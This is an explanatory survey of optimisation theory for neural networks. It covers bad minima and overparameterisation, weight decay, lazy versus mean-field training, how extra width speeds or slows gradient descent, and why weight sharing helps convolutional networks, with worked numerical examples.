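### A narrower network with quadratic neurons

With one unusual activation, the loss can be free of bad minima at widths well below n. Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, studied a two-layer network whose neurons square their totals and whose output weights all equal 1:

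f(x) = (w₁·x)² + … + (wₘ·x)²

If the network has at least as many neurons as inputs, its loss has no bad minima and every saddle has a direction of negative curvature. This holds for any data, with a smooth convex loss and weight decay. A narrower network with m neurons and n training examples needs only m(m + 1)/2 > n, or a width of roughly √(2n). For 1,000 examples, 45 neurons are enough, because 45 × 46/2 = 1,035. For this case, Du and Lee had to add a tiny random quadratic penalty to the loss, which rules out exceptional cases with probability 1 and barely changes the lowest loss.

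A landscape of this kind lets gradient descent from a random start find a global minimum, but that minimum need not have zero error. The outputs of this network are never negative, so it cannot fit a negative label, and at the smaller width it may not be able to fit arbitrary positive labels either. The theorem rules out bad minima without requiring that the network can fit any set of labels, as the earlier arguments did. However, the proof depends on the algebra of squares and does not carry over to ReLU.

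### What weight decay changes

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, greatly increases the width needed for a favourable loss landscape, as Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) found in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*. This may be surprising, since the penalty might seem to make the loss more convex and training easier. But while every exact fit is a global minimum without the penalty, a network trained with it has to find the exact fit with the smallest weights, or a compromise close to it, and there are far fewer such solutions.

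They studied two-layer ReLU networks and divided the weight space into regions with fixed activation patterns and output signs, as Karhadkar and colleagues did. Without weight decay, a width of order n/d makes bad minima rare among the regions. With weight decay, a width of order

min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ) · log(n/ε)

ensures that all but a fraction ε of the regions contain a global minimum and no bad one. For 100 examples with 10 inputs, n/d is 10 and nᵈ is 10²⁰.

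The proof uses the fact that some best network has at most n + 1 non-zero neurons. Any region that includes neurons with the same activation patterns as those neurons is good. It remains to find how many random patterns we must draw to collect all of theirs, when the number of possible patterns is of order min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ).

Boursier and colleagues used examples at right angles to one another to show that this much width is also necessary. Suppose there are 100 such examples, each of length 1 and with label 1. One neuron can fit them all with a product of output weight and weight vector of length √100 = 10, so the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 2 × 10 = 20. With a separate neuron for each example, the sum is at least 200. The exact fits with the smallest sum use only neurons that are active on all 100 examples and have positive output weights, and a random neuron is of this kind with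 probability 2⁻¹⁰¹. A random start therefore needs about 10³⁰ neurons to have a good chance of lying in a region that contains one of these fits. By Safran and Shamir's theorem on independent examples, 40 neurons are enough to give a random start a 99.9% chance of lying in a region with some exact fit.

The theorem counts regions but does not account for their size, although Gaussian starting weights are more likely to land in a large region. In experiments with Gaussian starting weights, Boursier and colleagues saw broadly similar behaviour, but for some data the landscape looked favourable at smaller widths. The theorem is also mainly relevant when the starting weights are large. When they are small, training with weak weight decay can end at an exact fit that uses few neurons but does not have the smallest weights, even where the landscape is favourable.

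The strength of the penalty also has to suit the width. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, studied two-layer ReLU networks whose output is multiplied by 1/α, with a penalty of β/2 times the sum of squared weights. They proved that if α grows faster with width than 1/β does, then for sufficiently wide networks the only global minimum has all weights equal to zero. Producing an output of 1 from an input of length 1 requires a penalty of at least αβ, which is about 10 when α = 1,024 and β = 0.01. Once αβ is large enough, any reduction in the prediction error is smaller than the penalty needed to achieve it.

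In their experiments, SGD drove the weights to zero in this situation, but the widely used optimisers Adam and AdamW, which adapt the step size for each weight, did not. Failing to reach the global minimum is an advantage here, because a network whose weights are all zero is useless.

For data with a single input, Eshima and Yamada described all the global minima exactly. A network of width m has 2m weights, and weight decay reduces the dimension of its set of global minima from 2m − 2 to m − 2. At width 100, that is a reduction from 198 to 98. In sufficiently wide networks, the set is connected with or without weight decay.

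### A proof that gradient descent succeeds

None of these landscape results describes the whole course of gradient descent. Sun and colleagues present a short argument that shows what a proof of that kind needs. Let G be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the network's n predictions with respect to its weights, and let e be the list of prediction errors. The gradient of the mean squared error is (2/n)Ge. If the columns of G are linearly independent, this gradient is zero only when all the errors are zero. Training can therefore stop only at zero loss, as long as the columns stay independent throughout.

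Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that in a very wide two-layer ReLU network it never does. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√m) · (a₁[w₁·x]₊ + … + aₘ[wₘ·x]₊)

Each output weight aᵣ starts at random as +1 or −1 and stays fixed. The hidden weights start as standard Gaussian numbers, and all inputs have length 1. With very small steps, the list of predictions u changes according to

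du/dt = H(y − u)

where y is the list of labels and H is an n × n kernel matrix. Its entry for examples i and j is xᵢ·xⱼ multiplied by the fraction of neurons that are active on both. This entry measures how much a step that corrects example j also changes the prediction on example i.

When the network is very wide, H at the start of training is almost equal to a fixed matrix H∞ that depends only on the inputs. For two inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, H∞ has ½ on the diagonal and ½ × ⅓ = ⅙ elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, ⅔ and ⅓, are the rates at which different parts of the error shrink. The slower part falls to 1% of its initial size in about 14 units of time. At an angle of 10 degrees, the smaller eigenvalue is 0.035 and the same reduction takes about 132 units, because the network responds almost identically to the two inputs. The smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive whenever no two inputs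 are parallel.

The rest of the proof shows that H hardly changes during training. A neuron can switch between active and inactive on an example only if its weight vector moves further than its starting distance from the boundary w·x = 0, and a Gaussian weight vector rarely starts very close to that boundary. If no weight vector moves further than a small distance R of order λ₀/n², so few neurons switch that the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2.

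While it does, the sum of squared errors shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). The speed of each weight vector is proportional to the remaining error, and it also contains the factor 1/√m. Adding up the movement over all time gives a total distance of at most

√n · ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m · λ₀)

where u(0) is the list of predictions at the start. For large m this is less than R. The two conditions then support each other. The weights cannot leave the ball of radius R until the eigenvalue has fallen too low, and the eigenvalue cannot fall too low until the weights have left the ball, so neither happens. For ordinary gradient descent with a step size η of order λ₀/n², the squared error is at most (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ times its initial value after k steps.

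The predictions change by a normal amount even though the weights barely move. In a network with m neurons, each neuron's weight vector moves by about 1/√m, and the network multiplies its output by another 1/√m, so each neuron changes the prediction by about 1/m. The contributions of all m neurons add up to a change of about 1.

Du and colleagues need a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) for a success probability of 1 − δ. With 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸.

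### Deeper networks and smaller widths

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proved a similar result for ReLU networks of any depth. The result applies to SGD as well as gradient descent, and to convolutional and residual networks (which add a layer's input to its output) as well as fully connected ones. The width and the number of steps need to grow only polynomially with the number of examples, the number of layers, and one divided by the smallest distance between two examples.

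Microsoft Research's *A Deep Learning Theory* explains the two main parts of the proof. First, near a random start, the gradient is large whenever the loss is large, so training cannot stall at a point with high loss. But the loss of a ReLU network has kinks, so a step against the gradient could in principle raise it. Second, extra width makes the loss smooth enough for such a step to lower it.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to keep their polynomials small, and acknowledge that they may not apply directly to practical networks. In other papers, the required width grows much more slowly with the number of examples. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, from about the same time (2018), analyses deep networks using a kernel matrix built up layer by layer. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Noy, Xu and colleagues,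 2021) uses a substitute network whose activation patterns stay fixed and which can be converted into an ordinary ReLU network at any time.

The biggest change came from *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (Nguyen and Mondelli, 2020), which requires only the first hidden layer to be wide. The other layers can have a constant number of neurons, as long as the widths do not increase after the second layer. The table combines that paper's comparison of earlier results with the widths from the other papers. The last column leaves out constants and the effects of depth and the data.

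| Result | Network | Width required | Examples only, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | deep, general activation | n²⁴L¹²/φ⁴ | 10⁷² |
| Du and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* | deep, smooth activation | n⁴ × a factor exponential in L | 10¹² |
| Noy and colleagues | deep, ReLU | n² × L | 10⁶ |
| Nguyen and Mondelli, standard start | deep, smooth, one wide layer | n² × a factor exponential in L | 10⁶ |
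| Nguyen and Mondelli, special start | deep, smooth, one wide layer | n | 10³ |

L is the number of layers and φ is the smallest distance between two examples.

Nguyen and Mondelli apply the argument that opened this section to the first hidden layer instead of the last. If that layer has at least n neurons, its outputs on the n examples are generically independent. If the weight matrices from the third layer onwards also have full rank, the gradient with respect to the second layer's weights is at least a positive constant times the error. They prove that training never destroys this independence. The activation must be smooth with a slope that never falls to zero, which excludes ReLU but includes smoothed versions of the leaky ReLU.

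The "standard start" is Xavier's initialisation, which draws the weights entering each layer at random, with variance equal to one divided by the number of inputs to that layer. The "special start" makes the second layer's weights very small and the later layers' weights large. A network with the special start needs only as many weights as examples, up to a constant factor, and no network can memorise arbitrary data with many fewer. However, practitioners do not use the special start, and the n² width for the standard start is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

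### Lazy training and its limits

Most of these proofs, including the first ones, work by showing that the weights stay close to where they started. Over such a short distance, the network is almost a linear function of its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output at the random initialisation θ₀, a regime called lazy training. These features do not depend on the labels, so the hidden neurons learn nothing about which aspects of the input matter.

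A linear model with features fixed in advance can do poorly on a problem that a few neurons can solve exactly. In one version of the sparse parity problem, each input is a list of 100 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of four of them. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose the four, and the resulting label functions are all uncorrelated with one another. A linear model with F fixed features can therefore explain at most a share F/3,921,225 of the variation in the labels, averaged over these choices. A lazy network with 1,000 hidden neurons has 100,000 such features, so it explains at most 2.6% on average. Yet five ReLU neurons with biases can compute the label exactly if each receives the sum of the four relevant inputs.

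Yehudai and Shamir proved a similar limit for an even simpler target, a single ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs. A weighted sum of random features can't approximate such a neuron well unless the number of features or the size of their coefficients grows exponentially with the input dimension.

These limits are consistent with the convergence proofs, which concern error on the n training examples, not on new ones. But they suggest that the proofs describe a different process from the one that makes trained networks useful. Ding and colleagues cite numerical evidence that practical training is not lazy, and the neurons in Tsikouras and colleagues' analysis turn far from their starting directions. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite their follow-up proof that three-layer residual networks can learn some functions more efficiently than any kernel method. Nguyen and Mondelli's proof does not use a kernel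 approximation, and the standard one is not defined for their narrow layers.

### Infinitely many neurons that do move

The mean-field analysis lets the neurons move. It divides the network's output by m instead of √m:

f(x) = (1/m) · (a₁[w₁·x]₊ + … + aₘ[wₘ·x]₊)

Each neuron now contributes only 1/m of the output, so the neurons have to move substantially to change the predictions. Their features can therefore adapt to the labels. As m grows, it becomes natural to track the distribution of neurons over weight settings instead of each neuron.

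The prediction is an average over this distribution, so it is linear in the distribution, and the loss is convex in the distribution. For example, in the two-weight network from the first section, with loss (vw − 1)², averaging the weights of the solutions v = w = 1 and v = w = −1 gives v = w = 0, where the loss is 1. In a wide network, half the neurons can take the first solution and half the second. Each neuron's product vw is then 1, so the average is also 1 and the loss is zero.

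Convexity alone does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the global minimum, because gradient descent can only move existing neurons step by step, and they may get stuck. Chizat and Bach used optimal transport, which describes how to move one distribution into another, to study when training reaches the global minimum. Mei and colleagues showed that, in the limit of large width, a partial differential equation describes SGD on the population loss.

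Du and colleagues point out that Chizat and Bach's guarantee needs infinitely many neurons, and that the argument behind it is not fully rigorous for ReLU networks. Unlike the lazy-training proofs, neither approach gives a finite width at which a network is certain to fit its training set. Boursier and colleagues cite a proof that even infinitely wide ReLU networks can converge to bad minima of the ordinary training loss if their starting weights are small enough.

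## Does extra width speed training up or slow it down?

Sareen and colleagues trained student networks of increasing width to match fixed teacher networks, and the wider students needed fewer steps. Three years earlier, Xu and Du (2023) had proved in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* that a student with even one neuron too many can converge exponentially more slowly than one of exactly the right size. The two results concern different parts of training, since extra width can speed up the fall to a low loss but slow convergence from there to zero.

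### How splitting a neuron rescales the curvature

An even split replaces a hidden neuron with m copies. Each copy keeps the incoming weights w and takes an equal share a/m of the outgoing weight a, so the network's function does not change. Sareen and colleagues call the incoming weights "duplicated" and the outgoing weight "split".

The curvature of the loss does change. Suppose the network already fits its target exactly, so that the loss grows with the square of any change in the output. A small change to one copy's incoming weights now passes through the outgoing weight a/m, so it affects the output only 1/m as much as before. Its curvature is therefore 1/m² of the original, and the total over m copies is 1/m of the original. A change to one copy's outgoing weight affects the output exactly as much as before, so the total over m copies is m times the original. The sum of the curvatures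 over all weights, called the trace, becomes

Tr(H′) = T + m·S + D/m

where H′ is the curvature matrix of the widened network. S and D are the total curvatures of the split and duplicated weights before the split, and T is the total for all other weights. With D = 8, S = 1 and T = 0, the formula gives these values:

| Copies m | Duplicated weights, 8/m | Split weights, m | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
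| 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 3 | 5.67 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 16 | 16.5 |

The trace is lowest near m = √(D/S), about 2.8 here. With more than eight copies, the trace is higher than with one copy, so more splitting is not always better.

A lower trace helps because an even split does not change the product of the non-zero curvatures, provided it duplicates as many weights as it splits. If the trace, which is their sum, falls while their product stays the same, the curvatures must have become more equal. Sareen and colleagues measure this with the *average-case conditioning ratio*, the arithmetic mean of the non-zero curvatures divided by their geometric mean. The ratio equals 1 when all the curvatures are the same and rises as they spread out. It takes all of them into account, unlike the condition number, which uses only the largest and smallest.

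Suppose there is one weight of each type, with curvatures 8 and 1, and the two do not interact. Splitting the neuron in two changes the curvatures to 4 and 2. The geometric mean stays at 2.83 and the arithmetic mean falls from 4.5 to 3, so the ratio of arithmetic to geometric mean falls from 1.59 to 1.06. The condition number κ falls from 8 to 2. With the best constant learning rate, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), so 19 steps are enough to cut that distance to 1% before the split, and 5 are enough after it.

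The improvement is smaller when the directions of highest and lowest curvature mix weights of both types. Sareen and colleagues found that, in trained networks, directions of high curvature involved fewer weights than random directions would. Uneven splits also help less. A 90/10 split of this neuron multiplies the product of the curvatures by 1.64, which shrinks the low-loss region around the solution.

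ReLU networks do not need extra neurons to have these better solutions. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by √m and dividing its outgoing weight by √m also leaves the function unchanged, and it gives exactly the same non-zero curvatures as an even split into m copies. A ReLU student no wider than its teacher therefore has solutions that are just as well conditioned. For a sigmoid, this rescaling would change the function, so splitting gives solutions that rescaling cannot. Sareen and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that well-conditioned solutions exist, not that training finds them.

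### Do wide students reach the better solutions?

Their experiments suggest that training often does find them. In one set, the teacher had 8 hidden neurons and the students had 8, 16, 32 or 64. The students used ReLU or sigmoid activations and trained with SGD or Adam on fresh Gaussian inputs until the loss fell below 5×10⁻⁵. The condition number, the largest curvature, the average-case ratio and the number of steps all improved steadily with width. The same happened with convolutional students of 32 to 256 channels matching a teacher trained on CIFAR-10. Wider small Transformers imitating a teacher trained on *Alice in Wonderland* were also better conditioned, and their loss fell more steeply late in training. Conditioning also improved with width when networks trained directly on house prices or CIFAR-10 labels, without a teacher.

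These measurements leave out the flattest directions, because Sareen and colleagues computed only the 100 largest curvatures for each student (50 for the Transformers) and counted very small ones as zero.

Extra width does not improve conditioning in every network or at every stage of training. Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024), in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, studied the Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the curvature matrix when the error is zero. In networks without activation functions, its condition number at a random start grew with the square of the depth if the width stayed fixed. Widening the layers in proportion to the depth slowed this growth or, with enough width, reversed it. But in a leaky-ReLU network with one hidden layer, tested on 500 handwritten digits, the condition number at the start rose with width. In an appendix experiment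 on part of the same data set, wider ReLU networks were better conditioned and converged faster. In the same paper, deleting weights from an image network before training raised the condition number and slowed training, which may partly explain why pruned networks are hard to train from scratch.

### The chance of starting near a solution

Sareen and colleagues' second claim is that a random start is more likely to land close to a solution in a wider network. They compare a student with exactly the n neurons it needs and a student with n + 1. Let Pₙ and Pₙ₊₁ be the chances that each starts close enough to a solution for its loss to be at most ε. Then

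Pₙ₊₁/Pₙ ≥ 0.156 · A · (n + 1)² · (1 + 1/n)ⁿ · (ε/C)^¼

A is the sum of the absolute outgoing weights at the solution, and C bounds how fast the loss grows in a nearly flat direction that the split creates. With A = 1 and ε/C = 10⁻⁸, the right-hand side is 0.49 for n = 10 and 1.8 for n = 20, and it passes 1 at n = 15. Because this is a lower bound, a value below 1 does not mean the spare neuron reduces the chance.

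The bound grows with n partly because the wider network has more solutions. Any of the n neurons can be split in two, in any proportion, and n + 1 neurons have n + 1 times as many orderings as n. The bound also grows because standard initialisation draws the weights of wider networks from a narrower range, so random starting points are closer together. The derivation assumes that the solution's weights fit inside this narrower range.

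The formula applies to networks with one input and one output. Sareen and colleagues say that larger cases follow the same pattern, but the width needed may be much greater. With d inputs, the two copies can drift apart in d directions, and each nearly flat direction contributes a small factor (ε/C)^¼.

### One neuron too many

Xu and Du used the same setup as the section on spare neurons, but with one of the simplest possible teachers, a single ReLU neuron v, and a student of n neurons. With one student neuron, the loss falls exponentially. With two or more, Xu and Du proved that from a small random start it falls as t⁻³, no faster and no slower, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. With all constants set to 1, the times are:

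| Loss to reach | One neuron, loss e⁻ᵗ | Two or more neurons, loss t⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 7 | 10 |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 10 | 27 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 14 | 100 |
| 10⁻¹² | 28 | 10,000 |

The mechanism is easiest to see with two student neurons placed symmetrically on either side of a teacher of length 1:

w₁ = λ₁v + λ₂u and w₂ = λ₁v − λ₂u

where u has length 1 and is at right angles to v. To match the teacher, λ₁ must reach ½ and the spread λ₂ must reach 0. λ₁ gets there exponentially fast. The two neurons are then like the separated halves of a split neuron, and their sum is wrong only on inputs that activate one of them but not the other.

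For small λ₂ these make up a share 4λ₂/π of all inputs, and the error on them is itself proportional to λ₂. The squared error is therefore proportional to λ₂ × λ₂², and the loss is approximately 4λ₂³/(3π). The force that pulls each neuron towards the teacher is proportional to λ₂², so it weakens faster than the spread shrinks:

dλ₂/dt = −(2/π) λ₂²

The spread takes about 16 units of time to shrink from 0.1 to 0.05 and another 31 to reach 0.025, with each further halving taking twice as long as the last. In the long run λ₂ is about π/(2t) and the loss is about 1.6/t³, so the unit constants in the table are roughly right. With a single student neuron, the loss grows with the square of its distance from the teacher and the force is proportional to that distance, so each halving of the distance takes the same time.

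The same kind of direction appears in Sareen and colleagues' analysis. If the incoming weights of two copies of a neuron move in opposite directions, a smooth network's loss rises only with the fourth power of the movement. The curvature along this direction is exactly zero, and the condition number includes only non-zero curvatures. A wider network can therefore have a better condition number and still converge more slowly at the end.

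Xu and Du's proof also requires starting weights at most of order n⁻⁴²²⁶ relative to the teacher, which is about 10⁻¹²⁷² for two neurons. In their simulations, every student with more than one neuron approached the same t⁻³ rate from starting weights of an ordinary size, so this condition probably comes from the proof technique.

A wide student converges exponentially in two exceptional cases, when all its neurons point exactly along the teacher and when all its neurons are identical. Random initialisation produces either case with probability zero. The second is also unstable, because tiny differences in direction between the neurons grow during training.

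### Before the slow stage

The same proof shows that wide students can train quickly at first. Training has three phases. The tiny neurons first turn towards the teacher, then grow until their sum is nearly as long as the teacher, and then enter the slow phase. During the second phase, the gap in length shrinks at a rate of about n/2 because all n neurons grow at once, so it closes ten times as fast with ten neurons as with one. Much of this advantage disappears if we tune the learning rate for each width, since the steepest curvature also grows with n and the largest stable learning rate shrinks accordingly.

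Even with such tuning, wider networks can have an early advantage. Wang and Abernethy (2020), in *Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration*, trained student networks of 1, 3 and 10 neurons to match a single teacher neuron that squares the weighted sum of its inputs. Every student made little progress at first and then improved rapidly. The wider ones got through this slow stage sooner, even when each width had its own best learning rate.

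While the weights are small, the student neurons hardly affect one another. For a teacher of length 1, the part of each neuron that points along the teacher grows by a factor of about 1 + 3η per step. The length of this phase depends on the combined size of these parts, which starts about √10 times as large for ten random neurons as for one. With Wang and Abernethy's settings (η = 0.001 and starting weights around 0.003), one neuron needs about 1,900 steps to reach the teacher's scale and ten need about 1,500.

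Wang and Abernethy also state that the last stage is exponentially fast at every width, but this cannot be right for more than one neuron. Suppose one student neuron already matches the teacher and a second, at right angles to the first, has a small length s. The second neuron adds ¾s⁴ to the loss and its gradient is 3s³, so s shrinks as 1/√t and the loss as 1/t². Their plots do not show this, probably because tiny starting weights leave the spare neurons so small that the slow stage begins at a very low loss.

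Xiong, Ding and Du (2023), in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, proved this 1/t² rate for a closely related problem. They recover an unknown low-rank matrix (one with few independent columns) from linear measurements by writing it as XXᵀ and training X. The error falls exponentially if X has exactly as many columns as the rank requires, but if X has more, the squared error falls no faster than 1/t², because the extra columns shrink very slowly.

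### Ways to avoid the slowdown

Xiong and colleagues found that a further increase in the number of weights can restore exponential convergence. They replaced XXᵀ by a product FGᵀ of two separately trained matrices. A superfluous column should contribute zero, so its effect reduces to two numbers f and g whose product p should vanish. Gradient descent with small steps gives

dp/dt = −p(f² + g²)

and leaves the difference f² − g² unchanged. If f and g are equal, then f² + g² = 2p and the product shrinks only as 1/(2t). If they start unequal, with f² − g² = 0.01, then f² + g² never falls below 0.01 and the product shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.01t). This rate is slow when the starting weights are small. Xiong and colleagues therefore also proposed a single adjustment late in training that makes the two factors much more unequal, after which the rate no longer depends on the starting scale.

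Another remedy is to adjust the learning rate during training. *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang, 2024) begins with the one-weight loss x⁴/4. With a constant learning rate of 1, gradient descent needs about 500,000 steps to get from x = 0.1 to x = 0.001. The *Polyak step* sets the learning rate to the current loss minus the lowest possible loss, divided by the squared length of the gradient. On this loss, each Polyak step multiplies x by ¾, so 17 steps are enough.

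In a network, Polyak steps alone do not work. The loss has a curved valley, which Davis and colleagues call the *ravine*, with steep sides and a very gently sloping floor. Many short steps bring the weights down to the floor. One long Polyak step then moves them far along the valley but also off the floor, so the algorithm repeats both stages. It needs on the order of log²(1/δ) gradient computations to get within δ of the solution. Davis and colleagues' proof that this works covers Xu and Du's problem with two student neurons, but not larger students.

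Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2026) simplified the method in *A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive gradient descent*. Their algorithm takes a Polyak step whenever the ratio of the loss to the 4/3 power of the gradient's length exceeds a threshold, which indicates that the weights are close to the floor. It needed 66 and 80 steps on two test functions, while the older method needed 84 on each. The new proof does not cover networks with spare neurons, because it requires a convex loss with a single lowest point, and these networks have neither property near their solutions.

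### Accuracy, starting scale and the target

How much the slow phase matters depends first on the accuracy required. Sareen and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 5×10⁻⁵. If Xu and Du's two neurons enter the last phase with a spread of 0.01, that spread contributes about 4×10⁻⁷ to the loss, so training would stop before the slowdown became visible. A spread of 0.1 contributes about 4×10⁻⁴, so training would have to go through part of the slow phase to reach the stopping loss.

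The spread left at that point depends on the starting weights, so smaller ones postpone the slow phase. In the theorem of Tsikouras and colleagues, about students that learn a linear function, the starting weights must shrink with ε to reach an error of order ε. Training time (steps times learning rate) then grows only as log(1/ε), although the number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε³, because single-example SGD needs a very small learning rate to average out its noise. Width adds only a logarithmic term to the bound. For 100 inputs, 1% accuracy and 90% confidence, going from 4 neurons to 4,000 raises the bound by about 13%. At any width of four or more, this problem has infinitely many exact solutions whose neurons do not line up with the target. SGD would stay at any of them if it started there, but from small weights it moves towards the aligned solutions.

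The t⁻³ rate also assumes unlimited data. With 1,000 training examples, once the spread is below about 0.0008, fewer than one example on average activates only one of the two neurons. When no example does, the two neurons behave like a single neuron on the whole training set, and the training loss, by then around 10⁻¹⁰, falls exponentially again.

Whether extra width helps also depends on the target. A single teacher neuron is easy to learn, so a student of the right size converges exponentially, and a spare neuron can only slow the last stage of training. With a harder target, such as the 17-neuron teacher in the section on spare neurons, a student without spare neurons usually gets stuck at a bad minimum, and avoiding that is well worth a slower last stage.

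## How can weight sharing make a convolutional network trainable?

Weight sharing reduces the number of free weights, yet Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues constructed targets on which gradient descent makes progress only with weight sharing. Their 2017 argument uses a target with one term that is easy to learn and one that is hard.

### An easy term and a hard term

The input consists of k patches, x₁ to xₖ, with d numbers each. A hidden filter u, which is a list of d weights with length 1, gives one result per patch, zᵢ = u·xᵢ. The label is

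y = z₁ + z₁z₂…zₖ

One student applies a single shared filter w to every patch, and the other has a separate filter wᵢ for each patch. Both already contain the rule that combines the results, so training only has to find the filters. The unshared student can represent the target exactly by setting all its filters to u.

The paper distinguishes the two terms by their *frequency*, a word from Fourier analysis that here means how many results a term multiplies together. The first term has frequency 1 and the product has frequency k. If every result is +1 or −1, the product changes sign whenever any single result does, while z₁ changes only with the first patch. High-frequency terms are hard to learn piece by piece. For example, someone who knows four of five random signs can predict their product no better than chance.

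### The pull on each filter

The effect on training is easiest to calculate if the inputs are Gaussian, the filters have no activation and every filter keeps length 1. The progress of filter i is then its overlap with the truth, aᵢ = wᵢ·u, which is 0 at right angles to u and 1 at the solution. Half the average squared error is

2 − a₁ − a₁a₂…aₖ  (separate filters)

2 − a − aᵏ  (one shared filter)

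The pull on a filter is the rate at which this loss falls as the filter's overlap rises. For the second patch's filter, the pull is a₁a₃a₄…aₖ, the product of the other k − 1 overlaps. A random filter with 100 weights typically has an overlap of about 0.1, positive or negative. With five patches, four overlaps of 0.1 give a pull of 0.0001, so the filter hardly moves. Four overlaps of 0.9 would give 0.66. The pull on each filter is therefore strong when the other filters are nearly right, but very weak at the start of training.

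The first patch's filter is an exception, because the easy term gives it a pull of about 1. It soon lines up with u, and the pull on each of the other filters then rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, because the product now has three weak overlaps instead of four. The easy term has no further effect on those filters, because it contains only the first patch.

For the shared filter the pull is 1 + kaᵏ⁻¹. With five patches and an overlap of 0.1, this is 1.0005, almost all of it from the easy term. Because every patch uses the same filter, lining it up with u on the first patch also lines it up on all the others. At an overlap of 0.9 the product adds 5 × 0.66 = 3.3 to the pull, which speeds up the last stage.

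Gradient descent with small steps changes each overlap at a rate of (1 − a²) times the pull. The table shows how long the overlaps take to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate.

| Target | Shared, 5 patches | Separate, 5 patches | Shared, 10 patches | Separate, 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy term only | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Product only | 69 | 343 | 1.3 million | 12.7 million |
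| Both terms | 0.8 | 53 | 1.0 | 1.4 million |

When the target is the easy, low-frequency term alone, a network with separate filters takes as long to train as its first filter, since the others do not affect the output. When the target is the product alone, sharing weights cuts the training time by a factor of k, but the time still grows exponentially with the number of patches. Adding the easy term to the product does not make training fast with separate filters either. The large gain comes only when the target includes the easy term and the network shares its weights, which is the main point of the 2017 paper.

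The table favours the separate filters because all their overlaps start positive. In half of all random starts, an odd number of the filters for patches 2 to k have negative overlaps. In those cases, once the first filter has lined up, the product pushes the other overlaps towards zero before any of them can grow.

### The cosine example

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also give an example built from cosines. With separate filters, the gradient is exponentially small throughout a ring-shaped region of weight space. Sharing the filter makes the problem strongly convex, meaning that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, with a condition number of at most 5. At the best constant learning rate, gradient descent then cuts the distance to the solution to less than 1% of its starting value in 12 steps.

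A calculation with Gaussian inputs shows where exponentially small gradients come from. The average of cos(v·x) times cos(w·x) is

½(e^(−‖v−w‖²/2) + e^(−‖v+w‖²/2))

Let w consist of k copies of the true filter u, and let v consist of k separate filters of length 1, all at right angles to u. Both squared distances in the formula are then 2k, and the average is e⁻ᵏ. This is 0.007 for five patches, 0.00005 for ten and 0.000000002 for twenty. The two waves cancel almost completely, so a small change to v barely alters how well v matches the target, and the gradient contains almost no information about where w lies. Rings matter because random starting weights fall within a thin ring around the origin. This happens because vectors with many random entries nearly all have about the same length.

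### What the theorems assume

The paper's two main theorems are about the target with the product. Gradient descent with a shared filter converges to the true filter, but with separate filters it makes no real progress for about d^(k/4) steps. Both theorems assume infinite data, so that gradient descent follows the population loss, and a student with the combining rule built in.

The convergence theorem also requires the shared filter to start with a positive overlap with u, which a random filter has with probability one half. This condition probably matters more for the proof than for training. In the calculation above, a shared filter with an overlap of −0.1 and five patches still has a pull of 1 + 5 × (−0.1)⁴, or about 1, towards the truth.

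The other theorem implies little about networks of realistic size. For d = 75 and k = 5, d^(k/4) is about 220 steps, which is not a long training run, and the theorem gives no positive lower bound on the probability that training stalls. The proof covers d^(k/3−3)/(ηk) steps of training, where η is the learning rate. For the same d and k, this is less than one step unless η is below about 0.0006. The exponent k/3 − 3 is positive only above nine patches, and it exceeds k/4 only above 36. The theorem therefore shows how the difficulty grows with the number of patches, but not how hard a problem with five patches is.

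### The experiment

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with shared and separate filters for 3,000 steps of SGD on three targets that combined the filter's results in different ways. The input patches had 75 or 100 numbers and were either Gaussian or cut from MNIST's handwritten digits. When the target had both an easy and a hard term, only the network with the shared filter learned it. The network with separate filters therefore stalled for much longer than the theorem's 220 steps, and it also stalled on non-Gaussian inputs, which the theorem does not cover.

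But the comparison is narrower than the paper's wording suggests. The "fully connected" network is locally connected and has no spare width. Without weight sharing, an engineer would normally use hundreds of hidden neurons, and the earlier sections showed that spare neurons can make training succeed where it would otherwise fail. The experiment does not test whether they would do so here.

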